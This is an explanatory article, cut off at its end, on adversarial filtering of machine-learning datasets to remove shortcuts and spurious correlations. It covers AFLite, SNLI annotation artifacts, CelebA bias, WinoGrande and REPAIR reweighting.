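# Adversarial filtering of datasets to remove shortcuts and spurious correlations

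## Dataset shortcuts and the filters meant to remove them

Adversarial filtering is a family of methods for cleaning the datasets used to train and test machine-learning models. An adversarial filter uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to find what in a dataset makes the answer too easy to predict. It then discards, replaces or rewrites the affected examples, or gives them less weight. Researchers have built such filters for photographs, text and tables of census records.

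A classifier is meant to predict a target label, written Y, such as the colour of a person's hair or whether one sentence follows from another. A shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the target label in a given dataset but is not what the task is about. For example, cows stand on grass in most photographs, so a classifier can score well by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail when the cow is on a beach. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, which holds in the dataset but need not hold outside it. A shortcut such as sex or age, on which a decision should not depend, is usually called a protected attribute, written A.

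Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people collect data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates the distinction with birds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. Better sampling would remove the signature, but a larger and more representative set of waterbird pictures would still contain the correlation with water.

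### Why a classifier learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels, but it doesn't determine which features the classifier uses to match them. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of distinguishing stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the arrangement changed. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller. High accuracy on a test set drawn the same way as the training set doesn't show which of these rules a model has learned, and real test sets are usually drawn that way. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on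 how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so accuracy looks fine until the model is deployed.

That explains how a shortcut can survive training. Why a network should prefer one is a further matter, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a quantitative answer. They treat learning as compression. A rule p has a total cost of

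L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut s is cheap to describe and somewhat inaccurate. A robust rule r is expensive to describe and more accurate. The shortcut has the lower total as long as

N < (L(r) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(r)).

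If the robust rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the learner switches to it at 100,000 examples. In tests on images of coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks changed the features they relied on as this theory predicts. They also describe a second threshold, at much larger N, past which a learner takes up complicated cues that are even more predictive in training and equally unreliable elsewhere, so adding data does not reliably solve the problem. By the same formula, a filter that deletes the examples on which the shortcut succeeds helps by raising D(s) but hurts by lowering N.

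Simplicity may not fully explain why networks take shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) fits the account above, finding that shortcuts in real data predict the label less well than the proper features but are more available to the network. Steinmann and colleagues, however, collect cases in which the shortcut predicts the label better within the dataset, because the proper features are noisier, and cases in which networks take a shortcut that is no easier to learn.

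### A text case: the second sentence in SNLI

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds about 570,000 such pairs. Each worker saw an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction).

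People who write many such sentences fall into habits. Given a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote an entailed sentence that left out her sex and mentioned "at least three people", a neutral one that added a motive (providing for her family), and a contradiction containing the word "not". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the traces of these habits annotation artifacts and measured them by training a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be nearly impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67.0% of SNLI right, against 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it got between 52% and 54%, against about 35%. A classifier given only part of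 the input is called a partial-input baseline, and its success above chance reveals a shortcut.

There are many clues, each of them weak. Hypotheses containing "nobody", "no" or "never" tend to be contradictions, while those with generic nouns such as "animal" tend to be entailments. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. The instructions are partly responsible. Their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became markers of entailment across the corpus. Even the most informative words are fairly rare, though, so removing a short list of them from the dataset would not achieve much.

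Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, still far above guessing. The gap suggests that the models rely heavily on artifacts, but it may overstate how much, since examples that one classifier gets wrong are likely to be harder for other reasons too. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models.

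### An image case: hair colour and sex in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for facial attributes. The standard experiment takes blond hair as the target label and sex as the shortcut. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, give the counts for the 162,770 training images:

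| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 (bias-conflicting) | 66,874 (bias-aligned) |
| Blond | 22,880 (bias-aligned) | 1,387 (bias-conflicting) |

An example is bias-aligned when the shortcut predicts the right label and bias-conflicting when it predicts the wrong one. The shortcut here is "women are blond, men are not". Bias-conflicting images are common overall because non-blond women are the largest of the four groups, but the other bias-conflicting group, blond men, makes up only 0.9% of the data.

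A classifier gains nothing by guessing hair colour from sex alone. Answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man is right for 89,754 images, or 55.1%, while answering "not blond" for everybody is right 85.1% of the time. Sex helps in doubtful cases. In the training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so the odds of being blond are about fifteen times higher for a woman. When the light is poor or the hair is somewhere between blond and brown, sex is strong evidence, and a classifier that uses it lowers its average error. O'Mahony and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the images about which an ordinarily trained classifier was least certain. One cluster had in-between hair colours, another had odd lighting, and a third consisted of plainly blond people with short hair or strong jaws, whose hair should have been easy to classify.

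Average accuracy can hide poor performance on small groups. The same classifier scored 95.4% overall but 47.8% on its worst group. The official test set has the same imbalance as the training set, with 180 blond men among 19,962 images according to *ExMap* (2024), so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on whichever combination of target label and shortcut the model handles worst. Another solution is an unbiased test set, in which every combination is equally common. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) uses one with 720 images, or 180 per combination, the most possible with only 180 blond men. Both measures rely on few photographs, so one more or one fewer correct classification among the blond men changes that group's accuracy by over half a percentage point.

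### Measuring the strength of a shortcut

In information theory, conditional entropy, H(Y|A), is the uncertainty about the target label Y that remains once one knows the attribute A. It is zero when A determines the label completely, so a low value means a strong shortcut. By the counts above, the uncertainty about hair colour is 0.42 nats before one knows the person's sex and 0.36 afterwards. (The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats.) Li and colleagues report the same 0.36 for CelebA. They also made an extreme version by keeping only the 89,754 bias-aligned images, in which every woman is blond and no man is, so H(Y|A) is zero.

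Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between hair colour and sex in CelebA, it is the difference between the two figures, about 0.06. The most important version for filtering is I(Z;A), where Z is a model's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before it gives an answer. I(Z;A) measures how much information those features carry about the protected attribute, and it is zero when they carry none. Researchers can compute H(Y|A) by counting labels, but Li and colleagues had to train another neural network to estimate I(Z;A).

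### The other datasets

HANS is a test set for inference models that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to catch three shortcuts based on sentence structure. The broadest is to assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. This correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies it too. HANS has 10,000 template-generated examples per shortcut, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of them. Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the broadest shortcut, since McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. Four models trained on MultiNLI mostly scored below 10% on the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, while random guessing would score 50%.

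ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. Its known shortcuts include background and surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cat with elephant skin, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits. In the training images each digit has its own colour, with some random variation, and in the test images the colours are random. Experimenters can set the strength of the shortcut by changing how much the training colours vary.

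IMDB here is a face dataset, not the film-review dataset of the same name that is common in text research. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018) describes its source as the profile pictures of the 100,000 most popular actors on the IMDb website, with labels for sex and date of birth that are often wrong. The women in it tend to be younger than the men, so age can serve as a shortcut to sex and vice versa. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) cut its 460,723 images to 112,340 by keeping only those whose labels agreed with a pretrained network's estimates, then drew two deliberately skewed sets from them. EB1 contains women under 30 and men aged 40 and over, and EB2 swaps the age groups. A classifier that learns from EB1 to infer sex from age will mislabel the faces in EB2.

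### From finding shortcuts to filtering them

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros wrote about bias in image datasets in 2011, before most of this work, and later papers on filtering still cite them. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the easy examples from SNLI but saw two difficulties. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, creating a new artifact in which "no" signals that a pair is not a contradiction. Easy examples also carry real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. They preferred to balance the artifacts across labels, or to have an adversarial system flag overused tricks while people were still writing examples.

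Deleting examples still gained supporters. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) argued that methods aimed at one known shortcut cannot remove shortcuts their designers haven't noticed. They studied AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering), which repeatedly discards the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably, and applied it to datasets including SNLI and ImageNet.

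AFLite is an example-level filter, meaning that it discards whole examples. Filters that replace or reweight whole examples are also example-level. An input-level filter keeps every example but rewrites its image or text to remove the shortcut, as the SABAF filter of Li and colleagues does with faces. Example-level filtering is limited because selecting examples cannot weaken a perfect correlation. In the extreme version of CelebA, for example, every woman is blond and no man is, so every subset that contains both hair colours has the same perfect correlation. Rewriting the inputs can in principle still remove the shortcut, but it may damage information the classifier needs.

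Filters also differ in the labels they need, and this often decides which one a practitioner can use.

| | Needs labels for the shortcut | Needs no labels for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs target labels** | Group balancing | AFLite |
| **Needs no target labels** | SABAF filter | Self-supervised methods |

Group balancing keeps an equal number of examples from every combination of target label and shortcut. In CelebA, that means 1,387 images from each group, or 5,548 out of 162,770. It also requires a shortcut label for each image. Delzer and Bender found that this requirement hinders many correction methods, because labelling by hand is often infeasible.

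The rows of the table separate target-specific filters, which use one task's target labels and have to run again for the next task, from target-agnostic filters, which can serve many tasks. Li and colleagues argue that target-agnostic filters cost less because protected attributes are few and can be labelled once, whereas new tasks keep arriving. The classifier trained on the filtered data still needs target labels. The self-supervised method they describe uses neither kind of label in its first stage, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image (cropped, flipped or recoloured) and different features to different images. This method changes the features that a later classifier uses and, strictly speaking, does not filter the data.

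AFLite does not need shortcut labels, so it can catch patterns that nobody has thought of, but its predictability score does not show why an example is predictable. A high score means only that most held-out predictions for the example are correct. An example can score high because of a shortcut, such as the word "nobody" giving away a contradiction, or because it is easy for a legitimate reason, such as a dog plainly being an animal.

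## Discarding the examples a simple classifier can predict

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite in *WINOGRANDE* to clean a large set of common-sense questions for a single benchmark. The following year, Le Bras and colleagues applied it to existing datasets and worked out that it approximates an ideal filter, which they call AFOPT, that finds the part of a dataset from which simple classifiers can learn least.

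### The ideal filter and why nobody can run it

AFOPT requires a minimum size n for the filtered dataset, a family M of simple classifiers, and a representation Φ, which turns each example into a list of numbers (an embedding). The classifiers are usually linear, meaning they predict the label from a weighted sum of those numbers.

For any subset S of the data, the representation bias R(Φ, S, M) is the best accuracy that classifiers from M can reach on held-out examples of S after training on the rest. AFOPT is the subset of at least n examples with the lowest R. Without the minimum size, a handful of contradictory examples would have the lowest R. If R is at chance, what a classifier from M learns from one part of the subset does not help it on the other.

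To make R measurable, Le Bras and colleagues define it as the accuracy of a classifier that is trained on S without a held-out group T and tested on T, averaged over every possible T of a fixed size. A dataset as large as SNLI has far too many choices of T to compute this average exactly. Finding the best S is harder still, because it would mean computing the average for every candidate subset. The number of ways to pick 92,000 examples from SNLI's 550,000 has more than 100,000 digits.

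The way round this is to split R into one contribution per example. Let c(i,T) be 1 if the classifier trained without T labels example i correctly, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy on T is the sum of c(i,T) over the examples in T, divided by |T|, the number of examples in it. So

R = average over T of [ (1/|T|) × Σ c(i,T), summed over i in T ].

Any given example falls in T with probability |T|/|S|. Swapping the average and the sum brings in that factor, |T| cancels, and

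R = (1/|S|) × Σ p(i), summed over i in S,

where p(i) is the average of c(i,T) over the groups T that contain i. This is AFLite's predictability score, and R is the mean score of the subset.

A few dozen random partitions give a usable estimate of every p(i) at once, and the estimates show which examples keep R high. AFLite deletes the examples with the highest scores, which does not guarantee the best subset because each score depends on what else is in S. Every deletion changes the training data for the remaining examples and shifts their scores, so AFLite re-estimates the scores after each batch of deletions. It does not consider in advance how a deletion would affect the other scores, which would require more computation. Le Bras and colleagues also describe a version that draws each batch at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores, but they did not compare it with always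 deleting the highest-scoring examples.

### The procedure and its settings

AFLite starts by training a warm-up model on a small part of the data. For SNLI, the model was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, trained further on a random 10% of the examples. For ImageNet, it was EfficientNet-B7, an image network trained from scratch on 20%. AFLite then permanently discards the warm-up examples, because a network's embeddings tend to separate the examples it trained on unusually well, which would make their scores misleadingly high.

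The warm-up model next converts each remaining example into an embedding, taken from the last layer before the output. For ImageNet, each picture's embedding is a list of 2,560 numbers. The method is "lightweight" because it computes these embeddings only once, whereas the earlier filter behind the SWAG benchmark retrained a neural network in every round.

AFLite then filters the dataset in rounds. In each round, it randomly splits the remaining data m times, each time training a linear classifier on t examples and recording its predictions for the others. It uses those predictions to compute a predictability score for each example, then deletes up to k of the highest-scoring examples that score at least a threshold τ. AFLite stops when fewer than k examples reach the threshold in a round, or when the dataset has shrunk to n examples.

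These are the values that Sakaguchi and colleagues used for WinoGrande and Le Bras and colleagues used for the other datasets. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| | Synthetic | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI | ImageNet | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers per round (m) | 128 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Training examples for each (t) | 100 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 32,700 | 10,000 |
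| Most deletions per round (k) | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 33,600 | 500 |
| Threshold (τ) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |

(The WinoGrande paper uses the letter n for the number of classifiers and m for the training size, which is easy to trip over when comparing the two.)

A larger m makes the scores less noisy. A larger t makes each classifier better but leaves fewer examples to score. A smaller k makes AFLite update the scores more often but requires more rounds. The threshold and the minimum size n both control how much data remains, so in practice only one of them determines the final size. For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues fixed n at 640,000 and set no threshold. For SNLI, they used the threshold to create a hard benchmark, which ended the run at 92,000 examples, and fixed n at 182,000 to create training data. Getting down to 92,000 in batches of 10,000 takes about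 40 rounds and some 2,600 linear classifiers, each of which takes little compute to train.

A threshold of 0.75 is further above chance on some tasks than on others, since random guessing would score 0.5 on WinoGrande's two options and 0.33 on SNLI's three labels. The scores also get noisier as the data shrinks, because each question receives fewer predictions. In WinoGrande's first round, 37,000 of the 47,000 questions fell outside each training set, so a question received about 50 predictions. Towards the end, each training set took 10,000 of some 12,300 questions, and a question received about 12. One prediction can then decide whether a question is removed, since nine correct out of 12 reaches the threshold and eight does not.

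### A run by hand

The following invented example has eight sentence pairs, four contradictions and four entailments. The warm-up model embeds each pair as a single number, which is higher the more the pair resembles a contradiction.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A boy kicks a ball | Nobody is playing | Contradiction | 9 |
| 2 | A dog leaps for a frisbee | The dog is asleep | Contradiction | 8 |
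| 3 | Two brothers cook dinner | The men are strangers | Contradiction | 6 |
| 4 | A cat naps alone | Two animals are napping | Contradiction | 3 |
| 5 | A dog runs in a field | An animal is outdoors | Entailment | 1 |
| 6 | Two women walk on a beach | People are outdoors | Entailment | 2 |
| 7 | A man posts a letter | The man is sending mail | Entailment | 4 |
| 8 | The street is empty | Nobody is in the street | Entailment | 7 |

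Pairs 1, 5 and 6 contain words that predict the correct label in SNLI ("nobody", "animal", "outdoors"). In pairs 4 and 8, the same kind of word predicts the wrong label. Pair 2 has no such word, but it is easy because a leaping dog is plainly not asleep.

Let each classifier train on three pairs (t = 3) and put its cut-off halfway between the average contradiction and the average entailment. Anything above the cut-off counts as a contradiction. Five random partitions (m = 5) might turn out like this:

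| Training pairs | Cut-off | Held-out pairs it gets right | Held-out pairs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 8 | 6.5 | 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 3.75 | 1, 3, 5 | 7, 8 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 4.25 | 1, 2, 6 | 4, 8 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 8 |
| 2, 6, 8 | 6.25 | 1, 5, 7 | 3, 4 |

In the top row, for instance, the only contradiction has the value 9 and the two entailments average 4, so the cut-off is 6.5. Pair 3 has a value of 6, which falls on the wrong side.

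Each pair's score is the fraction of predictions in its row that are correct. The classifiers label pairs 1, 2, 5 and 6 correctly three times out of three, pair 7 two times out of three, pair 3 two times out of four, and pairs 4 and 8 never. The mean score, which estimates R, is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.75 and k = 4, AFLite deletes pairs 1, 2, 5 and 6. If n is 4, the run stops there.

In the four remaining pairs, contradictions average 4.5 and entailments 5.5, so a high value no longer points to a contradiction. Training on each set of three and testing on the fourth gives two right answers out of four, no better than guessing. The filter is meant to have this effect, but it also removed pair 2 along with the shortcut examples. The warm-up model had placed pair 2 at the same end of the scale as "Nobody is playing", and the score depends only on that placement. A mislabelled pair would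 get a low score, so AFLite would keep it, and mislabelled pairs would make up a larger share of the smaller dataset.

The same thing seems to happen on real data. Le Bras and colleagues list an SNLI pair that AFLite removed, in which the premise describes a man smiling behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." Pairs like this share many words, which is a known artifact, but the inference is also sound. One of the pairs AFLite kept requires deciding whether people who throw tomatoes at each other are having a food fight. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can remove genuinely easy examples. They also note that many more neutral pairs than contradictions survived, so the filtering changed the balance of labels.

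### A planted cue

Nobody knows exactly which examples in real data contain a shortcut, so Le Bras and colleagues ran a test in which they planted one. They generated four datasets of points in concentric circles, labeled each point by its circle, and varied the distance between circles across the datasets. A linear classifier should fail on this data because a straight line cannot separate a circle from the ring around it. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, should succeed.

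They then gave every point some extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features came from a distribution specific to the class, so they indicated the label. For the remaining 25%, they were random noise. A linear classifier that used these features perfectly on the 75% and guessed on the rest would be right 87.5% of the time. The table gives accuracy before and after filtering.

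| Separation of the circles | Linear, before | Linear, after | Curved, before | Curved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

AFLite deleted most of the examples with the cue, and the linear classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance. The nonlinear classifier's accuracy fell by between 6 and 13 percentage points. Some loss was to be expected, since it had also been able to use the cue and now had less training data.

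This experiment shows that the procedure works when the shortcut is simple and the real task is not, since a linear classifier can use the planted cue but cannot learn the circles. It is doubtful that SNLI meets this condition. The warm-up model has been trained on the task itself, which pushes its last layer to make the labels linearly separable, whether through shortcuts or real inference. If RoBERTa has learned some real inference, its embeddings will make examples that require inference as predictable as those with a giveaway word.

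### Whether the repeated rounds are worth it

Filtering would take less compute if it trained one model, scored every example once and deleted the most predictable ones in a single pass. Le Bras and colleagues tried this on SNLI, keeping 92,000 examples, the same number as the full procedure. They then trained RoBERTa on each version and measured its accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. Lower accuracy means that fewer easy cues are left.

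| Training data | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.6% |
| Random 92,000 examples | 88.3% |
| Single pass, single model | 72.1% |
| Full AFLite | 62.6% |

The single pass achieves nearly two thirds of AFLite's reduction in accuracy relative to the random subset. The remaining third is a real gain, but it could come from AFLite's use of many classifiers, its re-scoring after each batch, or both. Lower accuracy isn't necessarily better, because a filter could also reduce it by deleting more of the legitimately easy examples.

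A related filter provides evidence about re-scoring alone. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) worked on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that asks language models to choose between a true answer and a common falsehood. Its 790 answer pairs contain a stylistic shortcut. For example, true answers contain more negations. They measured the shortcut with a simple classifier that uses six such surface features, without the question. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. When they ranked the pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58. When they refitted the classifier and ranked the remaining pairs again after every deletion, the AUC fell to 0.51 with 401 pairs left. Both versions used a single classifier, so the difference comes from re-scoring.

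### How AFLite built WinoGrande

WinoGrande is a large dataset modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. A typical one reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Changing "large" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The questions come in pairs like this, called twins, so that the shared words cannot favour either answer. Language models had still reached about 90% on a version of the challenge, and Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had acquired common sense or were relying on regularities in the questions.

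Paid crowd workers wrote new twins, each drawing topics from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers then checked every question. A question passed if most of them chose the right answer, they found the options unambiguous, and the words next to the pronoun did not give the answer away.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Written by crowd workers | 77,000 |
| Passed the check | 53,000 |
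| Used for the embedding model, then dropped | 6,000 |
| Entered AFLite | 47,000 |
| Left after AFLite | 12,282 |

Of the 6,000 questions set aside for the embedding model, RoBERTa, 5,000 were used for training and 1,000 for validation. AFLite removed nearly three quarters of the other questions in about 70 rounds, deleting 500 at a time. It stopped before the dataset shrank to the size limit of 10,000, so it must have run out of questions over the threshold.

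The deleted questions include a pattern that the human checks had missed. In one pair of twin questions, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The pleasant adjective describes the thing the monkey likes, and the unpleasant one describes the thing he ignores. No single word reveals the answer, because the pattern depends on whether two parts of the sentence agree in tone. A filter based on word counts would be unlikely to catch it.

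Sakaguchi and colleagues tried a filter based on word counts. To compare the methods, they took the direction in which RoBERTa's embeddings varied most and measured how differently questions with answer 1 and questions with answer 2 were spread along it. Their measure, the KL divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random deletion, 2.42 after the word-count filter and 0.12 after AFLite. The test favours AFLite, though, because AFLite had used those same embeddings to choose what to delete.

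AFLite also broke up many of the twin pairs, because it scores each question separately and often deleted one twin but kept the other. About a third of the remaining questions have no partner. For those questions, the pairing no longer guarantees that shared words cannot favour an answer.

More worryingly, RoBERTa did no better than chance on the filtered test set when trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions. When trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set, which includes those AFLite had deleted, it scored 74.7% on the same test, and with all 40,938 it scored 79.1%. The two smaller sets were nearly the same size, so size cannot explain the difference in scores. Either RoBERTa learned something from the deleted questions that it needed for the remaining hard ones, or the hard ones still contain weaker forms of the same shortcuts. In both cases, a subset chosen to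 make a hard test can be a poor training set. Sakaguchi and colleagues released the deleted questions as extra training data.

### Which labels it needs, and what it misses

AFLite is target-specific because it uses the target labels both to train the warm-up model and to check each held-out prediction. A version of CelebA filtered for hair colour is not particularly useful for a smile classifier, because the photographs that make hair colour predictable differ from those that make smiling predictable.

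No step in AFLite uses a label for the shortcut, so it could find the pattern of matching tone in WinoGrande without one. But the choice of embeddings limits what it can find, since a linear classifier can only use patterns that the embeddings make linearly readable. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three representations, 138,000 training examples remained with an older one based on word vectors, 109,000 with one from the language model BERT, and 92,000 with RoBERTa's.

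Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a similar dependence when they adapted AFLite to filter only test data. In each round, classifiers trained on the training set score the test examples, and there is no limit on how many the method can delete. With most of the 18 embedding models, the first round removed over half of the test examples, and stronger models tended to remove more. This leaves little for later rounds to remove, so this version behaves much more like a single pass than the original AFLite does.

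When the shortcut is known, targeting it directly can work better than AFLite, which does not use that knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite on TruthfulQA with their own filter, Audit-Prune, which targets the six surface features. For each answer pair, Audit-Prune adds up the features on which the pair follows the dataset's overall pattern (such as more negation in the true answer), weighted by how much the classifier relies on each. It deletes the pair with the highest total, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any pair that does not push the AUC over that limit, which in this run was 89 pairs. For AFLite, they used 64 classifiers on embeddings of the answers and deleted ten pairs per round. With 476 pairs left, the AUC of the surface features was 0.528 after Audit-Prune, 0.603 after AFLite and 0.715 after random deletion.

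So AFLite removed about half of the shortcut without needing anyone to specify it. Audit-Prune removed nearly all of it, but the comparison uses the same quantity that Audit-Prune minimises. Audit-Prune's subset could still contain shortcuts outside the six features, which AFLite might have detected.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several recent filters keep AFLite's loop but change the classifier so that a high predictability score means something more specific. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for benchmarks that ask questions about images and videos, using a method called Iterative Bias Pruning. AFLite's classifiers normally get a representation of the whole input, but here they get only the text. If such a classifier reliably answers a question, the question can be answered without the image or video, which is a fault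 in a test of vision even when the reasoning behind the answer is sensible.

VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, has many such questions. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". A text-only language model scored 24.7 points out of 100 on the benchmark without training, and 42.7 on held-out questions after training on the others. To prune VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues scored the questions with a quicker classifier based on hand-made text features, deleted the most predictable ones and scored the rest again. They then measured how much seeing the video improved the score of a model trained on similar questions. The gain was 12.4 points on the full benchmark. It was 14.1 to 14.7 after they pruned 54% of the questions, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 after they deleted the same number at random. This improvement was modest, and filters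 they wrote by hand for each type of question produced a larger gain of 16.7. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions in which they had found few learnable text patterns, pruning had no more effect than random deletion.

Unlike AFLite, a text-only classifier cannot detect a shortcut inside the picture, such as the grass behind a cow.

*ZenGen* (2026) separates easy examples from shortcut examples in a pipeline that produces training questions about social situations. The pipeline gives each question to the model being trained several times, with the answer options in random order, and counts it as too easy if the model is right every time. Another test removes the story, the question or the options and checks how well a model still does. Each example is then labelled easy, medium, hard, shortcut or bad, and those labelled easy, shortcut or bad go to a repair step suited to the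 defect. A question like the one about the sleeping dog would get a different label from one that "nobody" gives away, and neither would have to be discarded immediately.

Researchers now also routinely delete easy examples for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *R3* (2025) describes training data for reward models, which score the answers of other models. Its filter deletes every example that a small language model scores correctly in all five attempts, which cuts about 14,000 examples to 4,000. This reserves training effort for examples that a model can still learn from.

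## Reweighting examples, and other rules for choosing which to keep

AFLite either keeps an example or deletes it. Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts, so a photograph with a weight of 2 affects training as much as two copies of it would. Most reweighting methods rely on the same assumption as AFLite, that the examples a weak classifier gets right are the ones with the shortcut. This is often true, but for some shortcuts it isn't, and a filter then works better if it deletes hard examples.

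### REPAIR

Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, choose weights by first measuring how far a dataset favours a given set of features. The features might be the colour of a digit, or whatever a pretrained network extracts from one frame of a video. A linear classifier learns to predict the target label from these features alone, and R is the lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach. (The loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.) The bias of the dataset is then

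B = 1 − R / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the target label. A classifier that ignored the features and always answered with the overall label frequencies would have a loss of exactly H(Y), so B is 0 when the features are useless and 1 when they determine the label. With sex as the only feature for predicting hair colour in CelebA, R is 0.36 nats and H(Y) is 0.42, so B comes to about 0.14.

REPAIR gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and turns both quantities into weighted averages:

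V(w, θ) = 1 − [Σ w(i) log P(y(i) | x(i); θ)] / [Σ w(i) log p′(y(i))]

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, and p′(y) is the share of the total weight on label y. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts θ to lower the classifier's loss, which raises V and keeps it an accurate estimate of the bias. The other adjusts the weights to lower V, mainly by shifting weight towards examples the classifier gets wrong. In CelebA, one solution would give all four combinations of hair colour and sex the same total weight, so that sex no longer predicts hair colour. Each image of a blond man would then have about 52 times the weight of each image of a non-blond woman.

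To turn the weights into a dataset, one can keep every example with a weight of at least 0.5, keep the half with the largest weights, keep the top half within each label, or keep each example with a probability equal to its weight. Li and Vasconcelos tried all of these on Colored MNIST, then tested a network on the original grey digits, where colour could not help. Each rule reduced the colour bias and improved accuracy compared with random deletion. Using the 0.5 threshold and keeping the top half overall worked best when colour was a strong cue.

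They also applied REPAIR to videos of human actions, where a single frame often reveals the action, as a pool table does for billiards. A video network trained on all clips of twelve actions in the Kinetics dataset had a mean average precision of 61.5% on the same actions in another dataset, HMDB51. Training on only the quarter of clips with the largest weights raised this to 63.2%. The gain is small, and lower bias was associated with better results for only seven of the twelve actions.

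REPAIR doesn't need a shortcut label for each example, but someone has to suspect the shortcut and supply features that capture it and little else. If the features also described the shapes of the digits, REPAIR would give less weight to examples with legible digits.

### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) avoids choosing features by training one network to learn whatever is easiest and a second to concentrate on the examples the first gets wrong.

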